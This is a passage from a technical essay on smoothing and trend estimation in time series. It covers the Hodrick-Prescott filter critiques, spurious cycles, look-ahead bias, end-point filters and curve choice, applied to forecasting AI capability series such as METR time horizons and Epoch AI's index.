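Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, argues that this justification conflicts with how economists use the filter. If the model were true, the deviations from trend would be pure noise, yet economists apply the filter to find patterns in those deviations.

His main objection concerns the random walk. Let $L$ shift a series back by one period and $L^{-1}$ shift it forward. Far from either end of the sample, the deviation of a random walk from its HP trend is approximately

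$$y_t-g_t = \frac{\lambda(1-L)^3}{1+\lambda(1-L)^2(1-L^{-1})^2}\;u_{t+2}$$

Taking one difference, $y_t - y_{t-1}$, removes everything predictable from a random walk and leaves only the shocks. The HP filter in effect takes three more differences and then a long weighted average over past and future dates. The weights depend only on $\lambda$, so any pattern in the deviations from trend comes from the filter. At $\lambda = 1600$, successive deviations in a long random walk have a correlation of about 0.7. The slope of the trend seems to explain roughly 40% of the variance of the raw change over the next eight quarters, much as the slope of the five-point average seemed to explain the change over the next two steps.

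Hamilton shows the same thing with real data on the S&P 500 share index and US consumer spending from 1950 to early 2016. Quarterly growth in either series was hard to predict from its own past. Consumption growth did not help predict share prices, and share prices helped predict consumption at most modestly. After HP filtering, the deviations from trend in both series were highly predictable from their own past values and from each other. The filter must have created these new relationships, because the underlying data were the same.

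The filter also shows patterns in past data that nobody could have seen at the time. With the full sample, the HP trend in share prices is nearly flat through the 2000s, and the crash of 2008 looks like a temporary dip. An observer in early 2009 could not have known that prices were about to recover. When Hamilton computed the trend at each date from earlier data only, it rose in expansions and fell in recessions. Changes in this one-sided trend are still forecastable, as they are in a trailing average.

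The usual penalty also doesn't match the values estimated from the model behind the filter. Hamilton estimated $\lambda$ for 13 quarterly series by choosing the values that made the observed data most likely under that model. The estimates ranged from 0.023 for employment to 9.6 for the real interest rate, with 0.245 for US output, 0.94 for consumption and 1.4 for the S&P 500. At $\lambda = 1$, the weights halve in less than one quarter and the trend hardly differs from the data.

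These estimates show that the standard model can't justify the standard penalty, but they are weaker evidence against smooth trends in general. The model treats every departure from trend as independent noise, so it has to count an ordinary year-long recession as a movement in the trend, which lowers the estimated $\lambda$. A model with persistent cycles might support a smoother trend. Hamilton recommends a regression on past values instead of two-sided smoothing, but other economists dispute this.

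### Earlier work on spurious cycles

The statistician Eugen Slutsky described the basic effect in 1927. The English version is Slutzky (1937), *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*. He took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery loan and replaced each digit with the sum of ten neighbouring ones. Adjacent sums share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9. For sums of $n$ independent items, the correlation is $(n-1)/n$, which gives 0.8 for the five-point average.

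The sums rose and fell in waves. Slutzky plotted about 125 of them, from a series of roughly a thousand, beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves look very similar. The resemblance is partly due to his choice of which stretch to show, but waves appear throughout the series because neighbouring sums overlap. The British statistician George Udny Yule reached the same result independently in 1927.

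*The Meaning of Slutsky* (Mahon and Davies, 2009) describes two lessons that economists drew from this. The first is that cycles in smoothed data may be statistical illusions. The second is that the economy itself adds up random events, so inventions, storms and wars can produce real booms and recessions. Slutsky seems to have favoured the second. A harvest depends on many days of rain, he noted, and neighbouring outcomes that share causes will move together even if no one smooths the data.

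AI progress could work in the same way. Successive models from one laboratory often share training data, code and methods, so a single advance could improve several releases in turn. A smooth series therefore doesn't prove that the filter created the smoothness. An analyst can calculate how much smoothness the filter would have added to independent changes, and only smoothness beyond that amount could be evidence about AI.

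Fitting a straight line to a random walk can also create a false pattern. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, found that the residuals seem to contain a cycle whose most prominent period is 0.83 times the length of the sample, however long the sample is. For a seven-year AI series, that would be a wave of about 5.8 years, which on a chart would look like slow progress followed by an acceleration, or the reverse. Because a random walk tends to produce a wave like this around a fitted line, a single one is poor evidence that the pace of progress changed.

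Regressing a series on time can also make random change look like a trend. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that such a regression gives an $R^2$ of about 0.44 for a random walk with no drift. Collecting more data does not lower that figure, and the conventional tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one. Most AI series clearly rise, so a random walk with no drift is the wrong model for them. The result matters more for claims about the residuals, such as a claim that they have drifted upwards since some date.

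A regression line is the HP trend with an infinite penalty, so the work on straight lines and the work on the HP filter are related. Cogley and Nason made this connection in *Effects of the Hodrick-Prescott filter on trend and difference stationary time series*, a 1993 working paper and 1995 journal article. They showed that the filter can generate business cycles from random-walk-like data that contain none. Hamilton's formula for the random walk comes from their article.

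### Scoring forecasts against smoothed outcomes

Smoothing the outcomes flatters a forecast even if the forecaster used only past data. Suppose a forecaster at date $t$ knows every raw value so far, knows the drift, and makes the best possible forecast for two steps ahead. How large the error turns out to be depends on what the evaluator compares the forecast with:

| Outcome at $t+2$ | Part unknown at date $t$ | Smallest error variance |
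|---|---|---|
| Raw value | $u_{t+1}+u_{t+2}$ | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Centred five-point average | $(4u_{t+1}+3u_{t+2}+2u_{t+3}+u_{t+4})/5$ | $1.2\sigma^2$ |
| Trailing five-point average | $(2u_{t+1}+u_{t+2})/5$ | $0.2\sigma^2$ |

Scoring against the trailing average reduces the typical error by more than two thirds, because three of the five values in that average were already known when the forecaster started and the other two count for only a fifth each. A forecaster can safely use the trailing average as an input, but using it as the outcome makes forecasts look more accurate than either of the other two outcomes does.

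Comparing with a naive forecast does not fix this if the naive forecast also uses the smoothed series. Suppose the baseline is the last trailing average plus two periods of drift. Its error variance is $0.72\sigma^2$, and a method that tracks which shocks are still in the window can cut that variance by 72%. On the raw series, no method can beat the random walk with drift. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) makes this point about a random walk without drift, where repeating the last value is the best forecast in theory and any method that seems to do better does so by luck.

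In *The Second Biggest Error In Time Series*, the statistics blogger wmbriggs describes a poor forecast whose $R^2$ against the raw outcomes was only 0.03. The $R^2$ rose steadily as he smoothed the outcomes more heavily. He explains that heavy smoothing turns almost any series into something like a straight line, and any two sloping straight lines are perfectly correlated. The post is a polemic built on a few examples, and he concedes that smoothing sometimes lowers a correlation.

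Researchers make a related mistake when they process a whole series before dividing it into training and test periods. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing before the split leaks future data into the training period. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 published examples from various disciplines in which researchers broke a full series into components before setting aside a test period. Adding a single observation can noticeably change those components, including at earlier dates.

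*Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) gives a short proof of the leak for one such technique, the empirical wavelet transform. The transform gives past and future observations the same weight at the same distance, so components computed from the full sample always contain later data. Repeating the decomposition at every forecast date, with only the data available by then, prevents this. None of this work concerns AI progress, but the proof relies on the symmetry of the weights and would apply to any series.

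### Where later data enter AI series

Later observations can get into the earlier part of an AI series through several ordinary steps, and some of them do not look like smoothing:

| Step | How later data enter | One-sided substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Centred moving average on a chart | The window extends past each date | Trailing average |
| LOESS curve, which fits a small weighted regression around each date | The regression uses neighbours on both sides | Refit at each date to earlier points only |
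| Straight-line interpolation between records | Each value depends on the next record | Running maximum |
| Index estimated jointly from many benchmarks | New results change the scores of old models | The index as saved on each date |
| Residuals from a line through the whole series | Later points help to set the line | Residuals from a line fitted to earlier points |
| Smoothed training-loss curve | Later training steps affect earlier values if the window is centred | Trailing average |

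Interpolation is the most severe case. The slope of the line between two records is set by the second record, so extending the line from any point between them predicts that record without error. Suppose records arrive every six months and their gains are independent. In a monthly interpolated series, five out of six pairs of successive monthly changes fall within the same gap and are identical. The correlation between successive changes is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, slightly more than a centred five-point average produces. An analyst who interpolates only to give each month equal weight may not think of this as smoothing.

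A joint index such as the ECI is harder to assess. Its revised scores bring later information into any test of past forecasts, but not in the way a moving average does. There is no general rule for whether the revisions make the old scores look more or less regular. Measuring the effect would require saved copies of earlier versions of the index.

METR and Epoch AI fit the best-known AI trend lines to individual models rather than smoothed data, so a moving average can't have created those slopes. Fitting a line to all the data up to today and extending it also involves no look-ahead, because a real forecaster has all those data. Problems arise when someone judges the method's past reliability by how closely old points follow today's line, or smooths the points first and reads momentum into the result.

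A brief search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that measures this artefact in AI compute, dataset or benchmark series. For AI, the case rests on arithmetic that holds for any series with independent changes. It is doubtful whether AI series behave like random walks, and a dozen uneven points can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

The look-ahead remains even if that assumption is wrong. If the series instead follows a fixed line with independent noise, $y_t = a + bt + e_t$, the slope of the centred average is $b + (e_{t+2}-e_{t-3})/5$ and the next two-step change is $2b + e_{t+2} - e_t$. Both contain $e_{t+2}$, so their correlation is +0.5. The slope of the trailing average is $b + (e_t - e_{t-5})/5$, and its correlation with the same change is −0.5.

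The negative correlation is a real signal. After an unusually high reading, a series with a fixed trend tends to fall back towards that trend, so fast recent growth predicts slower growth. A centred average reverses the sign, so fast growth appears to predict more fast growth. For a forecaster, this is worse than finding false momentum in a random walk, because it also hides a pattern that could have improved the forecast.

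Short series make it harder to tell real persistence from an artefact of the filter. A centred five-point average of the 13 record-setting models in Epoch AI's trend leaves nine smoothed values and eight changes between them. Neighbouring changes share most of their data, so the eight contain about as much information as two or three separate changes, which is far too little to tell the two explanations apart from the smoothed series alone.

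A better check is to simulate several thousand random walks with the same release dates, drift and typical shock size as the real series, smooth each one the same way, and record how forecastable it seems. If the smoothed AI series seems no more forecastable than most of the simulated ones, smoothing is enough to explain its apparent forecastability. This takes an afternoon of computing and would provide a measurement missing from the literature.

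### Smoothing to describe the past

Two-sided smoothing is right for questions about the past, such as how fast the frontier moved during 2024 or how good the best model really was in June of that year. Later data are valid evidence here, and using them avoids the lag of a trailing average.

Averaging also reduces measurement error, which AI series have plenty of. Suppose the true level follows a random walk with shocks of variance $\sigma^2$, and each measurement adds an independent error of variance $s^2$. A single reading misses the true level with variance $s^2$. A centred three-point average misses it with variance

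$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{9}+\frac{s^2}{3}$$

The first term is the error added by including neighbouring dates, when the true level was different. The average is the better estimate whenever $s^2$ is more than a third of $\sigma^2$. If the two variances are equal, averaging cuts the error variance by 44%. The gain is smaller if the measurements share errors, as they do when models are tested on the same tasks.

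This is why wmbriggs's blanket rule against smoothing does not suit AI data. He makes an exception for data measured with error, if an estimate of the error comes from outside the series. METR's confidence intervals are a partial estimate of that kind.

Economists who defend the HP filter often want it to describe the past. Mei and colleagues found that HP trends tend to be too flat, but when they applied the filter to US output from 1959 to early 2022, the deviations from trend showed a trough in every official recession. The trend did not dip in the Covid recession of 2020, when output collapsed and soon recovered. That is a sensible description of a temporary shock, but it depends on the recovery being in the data. Hamilton's complaint about the 2008 crash also concerns the filter's use of later data, but he asks what an observer could have known at the time.

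A descriptive chart should show the raw points with the curve, give the width of the window, and mark where the window runs out of later data. A plain centred average stops there, but the HP filter and LOESS continue to the last observation by relying more and more on earlier points. The final stretch of their curves looks like the rest, although it comes from a nearly one-sided filter.

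## Estimating the trend at the end of the series

A forecast starts from the newest point, where a filter has no later data to use. Any estimate for that date requires an assumption about the missing observations, and that assumption largely determines the result.

If a frontier series measured in doublings has records of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, evenly spaced in time, the newest model is one doubling ahead of the earlier trend. A trailing five-point average, corrected for its lag, puts the current trend at 4.2, while a straight line fitted to the same points puts it at 4.6. Two records later, an analyst can compute the centred five-point average for that date. It will be 4.2 if the extra doubling was a lucky measurement and the next records are 5 and 6, or 4.6 if the gain lasted and they are 6 and 7. Each estimate is right in one case and needs a revision of 0.4 in the other, but the analyst can't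 tell from the first five records which case applies.

### Lopsided weights

A straight line fitted to five evenly spaced points gives each point a weight of one fifth in the trend estimate at the middle date. At the last date, the weights are −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, from oldest to newest. If each measurement has an independent error of variance $s^2$, the error variance of the trend estimate is $0.2s^2$ in the middle and $0.6s^2$ at the end.

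More flexible curves make this worse. *Real Time Estimation in Local Polynomial Regression, with Application to Trend-Cycle Analysis* (Proietti and Luati, 2008) calculates the weights for methods that fit a small curve around each date. Its main example is the 13-point Henderson filter, a local cubic fit that several national statistical offices use in seasonal adjustment. The table gives the weight that a date's own observation has in that date's trend value.

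| Curve fitted around each date | Six later points | One later point | No later points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Quadratic | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Cubic | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

At the newest date, the cubic trend estimate puts almost all its weight on the newest observation, so it removes hardly any noise. Once one later observation is available, that weight roughly halves. When Proietti and Luati applied the cubic to US housing starts, the estimates at the end of the series were rough, stayed close to the raw data and needed large revisions. Such rough estimates can produce many false turning points.

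LOESS has the same problem in a milder form. The window in the table has a fixed width, so only seven of its 13 points remain at the end of the series. LOESS usually uses a fixed number of nearest points, so it includes older points when later ones are missing. With its standard weights and 13 evenly spaced points, a local straight line gives the newest point a weight of about 0.39, compared with 0.14 in the middle. For a local quadratic, the weights are 0.64 and 0.26. Proietti and Luati see advantages in this kind of window when observations are sparse, but it brought no clear improvement in their applications.

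They accept some bias in return for less noise. They choose the end weights that minimize the expected squared revision, and require only that the filter reproduce a straight line, even where the underlying trend may curve. This worked best on all three of their series: Italian industrial production, euro-area order books and US housing starts. A filter that reproduces only a constant was too low in expansions and too high in contractions. On an AI series, which rises almost all the time, it would nearly always be too low. An analyst who extends a LOESS curve to the last date should therefore fit local straight lines, not quadratics.

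### The forecast inside every end value

Proietti and Luati also show that fitting a curve to the available points gives the same end value as extending the series with the curve's own extrapolation and then applying the two-sided filter. A local cubic therefore relies on a cubic forecast, which few people would make deliberately.

An analyst can fill in the missing future values with a better forecast. The best possible forecasts make the revisions as small as possible. *Cycle Extraction*, a working paper from the OECD, found that adding short-horizon forecasts tended to improve revisions for economic series. The procedure is circular for a forecaster, who needs the trend to make the forecast in the first place, but it does make the assumption about future values explicit.

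The right assumption depends on whether shocks last. The next table compares four estimates of the current level when the drift is known. In the middle column, the series follows a fixed line with measurement errors of variance $s^2$. In the last column, it is a random walk with shocks of variance $\sigma^2$, measured without error.

| Estimate of the current level | Error variance, fixed line | Error variance, random walk |
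|---|---|---|
| Newest raw point | $s^2$ | 0 |
| Straight line through the last five points | $0.6s^2$ | $0.24\sigma^2$ |
| Centred five-point average, with two drift forecasts filling the gap | $0.44s^2$ | $0.2\sigma^2$ |
| Trailing five-point average plus two periods of drift | $0.2s^2$ | $1.2\sigma^2$ |

The trailing average is the most accurate on a fixed line and the least accurate on a random walk, while the raw point is the reverse. The other two fall in between in both cases. If a series has both lasting shocks and measurement error, the two columns add together, and the forecast-filled average is then more accurate than the raw point whenever $\sigma$ is less than about 1.7 times $s$.

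METR's horizons have an $s$ of roughly half a doubling, so averaging would help if a typical lasting shock between records were smaller than about 0.8 doublings. If models share three quarters of the error variance because METR tests them on the same tasks, averaging can reduce only the other quarter, and the threshold falls to about 0.4 doublings. A typical shock could plausibly be larger or smaller than that threshold.

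### Trailing averages and exponential smoothing

On a steady trend $y_t = a + bt$, the trailing five-point average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=0}^{4}\big(a+b(t-j)\big) = a + b(t-2)$$

A trailing average of $n$ points lags the trend by $(n-1)/2$ periods, so a five-point average shows the trend as it stood two periods earlier. The 13 record-setting models in Epoch AI's data arrived about 1.75 months apart on average, so a five-point average of them lags by about three and a half months, which puts it about four ECI points below the trend.

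Adding $2b$ removes the lag if the slope is constant. If the pace has just changed, the correction uses a slope that is partly out of date.

Exponential smoothing replaces the sharp cutoff of a moving average with weights that fade gradually. Its simplest form moves the estimated level a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new observation, and on a steady trend it lags by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ periods. With $\alpha$ at one third, that is two periods, the same as for the five-point average. Adding an estimated slope $b_t$ removes most of the lag:

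$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1})$$
$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\phi b_{t-1}$$

The forecast $k$ periods ahead is $\ell_t + (\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^k)\,b_t$. When $\phi$ is 1, this is Holt's method, and the forecast is a straight line. When $\phi$ is below 1, the trend is damped, so each further period adds less growth than the one before. Damping limits the forecast error caused by a noisy slope estimate at the end of the series.

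However, damping assumes that progress will slow down. With monthly data and $\phi$ at 0.9, the forecast can never rise by more than nine months of growth at the current rate. For a time horizon that doubles every four months, this means at most 2.25 more doublings. With $\phi$ at 0.98, the forecast for two years ahead contains about 19 months of growth instead of 24. An analyst can defend mild damping over a few months as caution, but a long forecast with heavy damping predicts a plateau and needs evidence for one.

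### The one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter

The Kalman filter computes a one-sided version of the HP trend by repeating a short cycle:

1. Extend the last estimated level by one period at the last estimated slope.
2. Subtract this prediction from the new observation to get the surprise.
3. Move the level by one fraction of the surprise and the slope by a smaller one.

At the usual quarterly penalty of 1600, the fractions settle at about 0.20 for the level and 0.022 for the slope. The newest observation therefore has a weight of 0.20, whereas in the middle of a two-sided HP trend, each date's own observation has a weight of 0.056. With those fractions, the three steps are Holt's method. *The Holt-Winters filter and the one-sided HP filter* (2022), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes this close correspondence.

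Using a one-sided filter removes the look-ahead but doesn't improve the end estimates. Each point of a one-sided trend is the last point of a two-sided trend fitted to the data up to that date. Ganev (2020), in *Real-Time vs. Full-Sample Performance of One-Sided and Two-Sided HP Filters*, compared the two versions on the output of 27 EU countries and concluded that the one-sided filter spreads the end-point bias over the whole series.

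The one-sided filter also separates trend from deviation differently. In *On Adjusting the One‐Sided Hodrick–Prescott Filter* (*Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, 2026), Wolf, Mokinski and Schüler argue that economists should not treat it as a real-time copy of the two-sided filter. They give the details in a 2020 working paper. At a penalty of 1600, they find that the two-sided filter leaves only 1% of the variance of a 17-year cycle in the deviations from trend, while the one-sided filter leaves 8%. Short fluctuations should all count as deviations, but the one-sided filter leaves only about 80% of their variance there. Its trend therefore misses part of the long swings and follows some of the noise.

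They propose two adjustments: use a lower penalty, then multiply the deviations by a constant.

| Two-sided penalty | Adjusted one-sided penalty | Multiply deviations by |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 (yearly data) | 2.45 | 1.80 |
| 1600 (quarterly data) | 650 | 1.15 |
| 400,000 (financial cycles, quarterly data) | 163,101 | 1.04 |

The correction can change conclusions. In one application, financial cycles looked 72% more volatile than business cycles before the adjustment and nearly equally volatile after it. The adjustments do not correct timing shifts, which every one-sided filter introduces in some fluctuations.

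The first row matters most for AI because a short series usually calls for a small penalty, and the two filters differ most when the penalty is small. At a penalty of 6.25, the one-sided trend gives the newest point a weight of about 0.60, compared with 0.23 for a point in the middle of a two-sided trend. Wolf and colleagues calculated the one-sided weights for a sample of 1,000 observations, so their constants are only a rough guide for a series of 15.

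Blöchl (2014), in *Reducing the Excess Variability of the Hodrick-Prescott Filter by Flexible Penalization*, varies the penalty to reduce noise in the two-sided filter's trend estimates at the end of the series. A heavier penalty near the end would make the trend steadier but slower to follow a real change of pace.

### Hamilton's regression

To use the regression that Hamilton recommends, choose a horizon $h$, pair each value with the four values available $h$ periods earlier, and fit by least squares:

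$$y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_1y_t + \beta_2y_{t-1} + \beta_3y_{t-2} + \beta_4y_{t-3} + v_{t+h}$$

The fitted value is the trend at $t+h$, and the error $v_{t+h}$ is the deviation from it. Hamilton suggests a two-year horizon for business cycles, so $h = 8$ for quarterly data and $h = 2$ for annual data.

In a large sample the regression adapts to the process behind the data, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether shocks last. For a random walk, the coefficient on the latest value approaches 1 and the other three approach 0. For a fixed line with independent noise, all four coefficients approach one quarter, which averages out some of the noise.

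Moura (2022), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter: Comment*, applied Hamilton's own test to Hamilton's method. On a random walk, the method's deviation from trend is the sum of the last $h$ shocks, so neighbouring deviations overlap, as Slutsky's lottery sums did. When $h$ is eight, the correlation between neighbours is 0.875. For US share prices and consumption, Moura measured correlations of 0.89 and 0.90 with Hamilton's method, compared with 0.76 and 0.81 with the HP filter, so Hamilton's deviations were more persistent.

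Moura raises two other objections. The trend for a given date is a forecast made eight quarters earlier, so it followed the dot-com boom and the 2008 crash with a delay of exactly two years. The choice of $h$ is also somewhat arbitrary. Halving $h$ roughly halves the variance of the deviations, and Moura finds no conclusive argument for any particular value. He concludes that the two filters are different ways to look at the data and that neither is clearly better.

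The objection about persistence is correct, but Hamilton had acknowledged it in a footnote. He claims that data from date $t$ should not predict the deviation at $t+h$, and overlapping shocks don't contradict that. The lag is a serious fault in a chart of the past, but it matters much less to a forecaster, who can put the four latest values into the regression to forecast $h$ periods ahead without estimating today's trend.

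In *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data* (2020), Hodrick himself tested Hamilton's regression and the HP filter on artificial data that resembled US output. The regression did better on simple series such as a random walk, and the HP filter did better when the trend's growth rate changed slowly. The simple series have no separate trend and cycle, so Hodrick scored them by Hamilton's definitions, which probably helped the regression.

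Franke, Kukacka and Sacht (2024), in *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending?*, also favour the HP filter. In one demonstration they added a regular 9.5-year wave and a little noise to a straight trend. The HP deviations had a correlation of 0.96 with the true wave, while the Hamilton deviations had a correlation of 0.24, mainly because they were shifted by about two years. However, the HP filter shrank the wave to a little over half its true size.

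These simulations are of little use for judging estimates of the newest point, because they compare how well the methods reconstruct a whole past series, where the HP filter can use later data. Schüler (2018), in *On the cyclical properties of Hamilton's regression filter*, found that Hamilton's estimates were more robust than the HP filter's at the end of the sample. Moura accepts this improvement but cites results for New Zealand in which it was small.

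The data are unlikely to show which of Hodrick's settings applies to AI. He simulated 5,000 series, each 289 quarters long, in which the growth rate drifted like a random walk. A standard test wrongly rejected that drift in every series. An analyst with 15 to 30 data points has even less chance of detecting it.

### Accuracy, timeliness and smoothness

An accurate forecast can still look late on a chart. In *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier*, Wildi (2026) takes a series in which each shock fades over ten periods and computes the five-period-ahead forecast with the smallest possible squared error. This forecast has a correlation of only about 0.51 with the value it is meant to predict, compared with 0.86 with the current value. When plotted over time, the forecast moves with the series rather than ahead of it.

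Wildi's remedy limits how strongly the forecast may correlate with the present, then finds the best forecast within that limit. In effect, it subtracts a multiple of the current estimate from the ordinary forecast. This makes turning points appear earlier but increases the squared error. He proves that his methods give the greatest possible lead for each level of accuracy, so the analyst only has to choose how much accuracy to give up for an earlier signal. The published results cover series without a trend. Wildi states that the method extends to series with a trend but does not demonstrate it.

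Someone who wants an early warning that AI progress has changed pace might accept that tradeoff, but it doesn't help in forecasting when horizons will reach a working month, because the size of the error matters most there.

One-sided filters are noisier than two-sided ones and so change direction too often. *Zero Crossings on the Accuracy-Smoothness Frontier* (Wildi, 2026) addresses this problem for trending series by fixing the expected time between turning points and minimising the squared error subject to that constraint. Wildi reports smaller errors than those of the one-sided HP trend at the same rate of turning points, particularly around the turns.

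His formula also shows how easily smoothing creates apparent phases. If changes are normally distributed and successive ones have a correlation of $\rho$, they cross their mean every $\pi/\arccos\rho$ periods on average. That is every two periods for independent changes, and every 4.9 for the changes in a five-point average of a random walk, where $\rho$ is 0.8. A chart of smoothed growth would therefore switch between "fast" and "slow" about every five periods, even if the underlying pace never changed.

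### What suits a short AI series

For most AI forecasts, it is best to fit the raw points directly. A fitted line already averages out noise, so smoothing first adds little and causes problems. A trailing average shifts the line two periods late, a centred average drops the newest two records, and both make the residuals look smaller and more alike than they are.

A line fitted to the whole series is also much steadier at the end than a local one. With evenly spaced points, the newest point has a weight of 0.60 in the end value of a five-point line, 0.24 in that of a 15-point line and 0.13 in that of a 30-point line. The difference is larger for the slope, which matters more to a long forecast. If the newest record is one doubling too high by luck, it raises the slope of a five-point line by 0.2 doublings per period and that of a 15-point line by 0.025. Ten periods later, the slope error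 alone amounts to two doublings for the five-point line and a quarter of a doubling for the 15-point line. A line through the whole series will miss a recent change of pace, but an analyst can address this by choosing and testing a start date.

Hamilton's full regression needs more data than most AI series have. A series of $T$ points provides $T-h-3$ rows for estimating five coefficients. With $h$ at four, Epoch AI's 13 records provide six rows, which leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the error. With $h$ at eight, they provide two rows, too few to estimate the coefficients, and even 30 points would provide only 19 rows, most of which overlap. Hamilton warns that large-sample results may not hold in small samples, especially as $h$ grows.

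Uneven dates cause a further problem. Four consecutive records might span three months or a year, so "eight records ahead" doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Hamilton's regression-free version avoids both problems by using the change $y_{t+h}-y_t$. For AI, an analyst can compare the best score today with the best score a year earlier. This comparison needs no coefficients, but its accuracy depends entirely on the measurement errors in the two scores.

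If the slope seems to vary, a Kalman filter suits AI data better than the other smoothers. It can extend the level by the actual number of days since the last release, so the records don't have to be evenly spaced. It can also give each model its own measurement error, so that a horizon with an interval from 5 to 40 hours moves the trend less than a precisely measured one. Its weakness is that 15 to 30 points can't determine the penalty reliably. An analyst should show the forecast for several penalties and treat the spread as part of the uncertainty.

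Smoothing is more useful for dense data, such as a training-loss curve with thousands of steps. A lag of a few steps hardly matters there, and the noise between steps can hide the trend.

### Plotting the revisions

Anyone who does smooth up to the last date can check how reliable the end values have been:

1. For each past date, drop everything that came later, rerun the whole method and save the value for the last date. Re-estimate any coefficients or penalties as well.
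2. Compute the two-sided values for the same dates from the full series, leaving out the newest dates, whose values are not yet final.
3. Subtract the saved value from the two-sided one and plot the differences by date.

If revisions to a rising series are mostly positive, its end values lag the trend. In Epoch AI's November 2025 record, for example, the later centred average was 3.3 points above the trailing one, a gap equal to nearly three months of progress. If revisions instead swing widely in both directions, the end values follow noise.

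If the raw points are as close to the final values as the saved estimates are, smoothing at the end of the series has achieved nothing. With 13 records and a five-point window, this comparison is possible at only seven dates, and their windows overlap, so only a large difference is informative. A small revision doesn't prove that a forecast is good, because forecasts have to be tested against later raw data.

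Changes to the data can also cause revisions. Running the test once on today's figures cut off at each date, and once on saved vintages, separates the causes. For example, METR's correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 0.27 doublings. The end of a line fitted to five evenly spaced points, the last being that model, would have dropped by 0.16 doublings even though no new model had come out.

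## Choosing the scale and the shape of the curve

A forecaster who fits the raw points still has to choose a curve. Several curves can pass within measurement error of every past point and still give dates for a future milestone that are years apart, because each is based on a different assumption about how growth depends on the level already reached.

### Four curves

| Curve | Formula | Growth, $dy/dt$ | Assumption about the future |
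|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | $b$ | The same absolute gain every year |
| Exponential | $y = y_0e^{rt}$ | $ry$ | The same percentage gain every year |
| Logistic | $y = \dfrac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_m)}}$ | $ry\,(1-y/K)$ | Growth fades as $y$ approaches a ceiling $K$ |
| Hyperbolic | $y = \dfrac{A}{t^*-t}$ | $y^2/A$ | Percentage growth keeps rising, and $y$ becomes infinite at the date $t^*$ |

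The logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, has its inflection at $t_m$, where absolute growth peaks and $y$ is half of $K$.

A straight line or an exponential through benchmark scores will sooner or later pass 100%, so a logistic suits them better. If the analyst knows the ceiling, it is also easy to fit, because

$$\ln\frac{y}{K-y} = r\,(t-t_m)$$

is a straight line in $t$. Wrong answers in the key can lower the ceiling below 100%, and on a multiple-choice test with four options the curve should start from 25%, not zero.

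An analyst who doesn't know the ceiling can estimate it from evidence outside the series. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast*, written for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In one of their methods, they fitted a logistic to the record scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks whose scores have no fixed maximum. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reached 1.5, their threshold for saturation, in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by around half a year. Human scores alone were enough to rule out a low ceiling, since the best tenth of human attempts scored above about 1.2.

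Training compute and time horizons have no built-in limit, so an exponential is the usual starting point for fitting them, while the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line. The same steady progress can appear as an exponential, a straight line or a logistic curve, depending on what is measured. If a model's capability $C_m$ rises linearly over time, the ECI formula gives a logistic curve for the score on each benchmark. If $\log h$ rises linearly, METR's formula gives a logistic curve for the success rate on tasks of any fixed length. A single benchmark levelling off near its maximum is therefore not evidence that progress has slowed.

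### Errors in minutes or in doublings

The fitted curve also depends on how the analyst measures a miss. Least squares on raw values minimises the first sum below, and least squares on logarithms minimises the second, where $f_i$ is the curve's value for model $i$:

$$\sum_i (y_i-f_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \sum_i (\log_2 y_i-\log_2 f_i)^2$$

Suppose a curve predicts 240 minutes for a model with a horizon of 200 minutes, and 40 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes. The errors are 40 and 36 minutes, so they count about equally in a fit to the raw values, although the first prediction is off by 20% and the second by a factor of ten. On a log scale the errors are 0.26 and 3.3 doublings, and after squaring, the tenfold error counts about 160 times as much. In a series that spans seconds to hours, a fit to the raw values follows the newest few models, and the rest have almost no effect on it.

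Whether to fit raw values or their logarithms depends on the measurement errors. METR's horizons are uncertain by a factor of about two, which is hours for the newest models and a second or two for GPT-2, so logarithms suit them. Raw values would be right if every horizon were uncertain by the same number of minutes.

Percentage scores need different treatment because the sampling variance of a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions is $p(1-p)/n$, which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Converting the scores to logits and fitting an unweighted line would give too much influence to scores near 0% and 100%, where one extra correct answer changes the logit a lot. Fitting a logistic curve to the counts of right and wrong answers by maximum likelihood avoids this.

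### Why early data hide a ceiling

Well before its inflection, a logistic is nearly the same as the exponential

$$E(t) = K e^{r(t-t_m)}$$

Substituting $E$ into the logistic formula gives $y = KE/(K+E)$, and the proportional gap between the two curves is then

$$\frac{E-y}{E} = \frac{E}{K+E} = \frac{y}{K}$$

This is exact. A logistic at a tenth of its ceiling is 10% below its initial exponential, whatever its growth rate.

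| Level as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall from the exponential | Shortfall in doublings | Initial doubling times left before the inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.15 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
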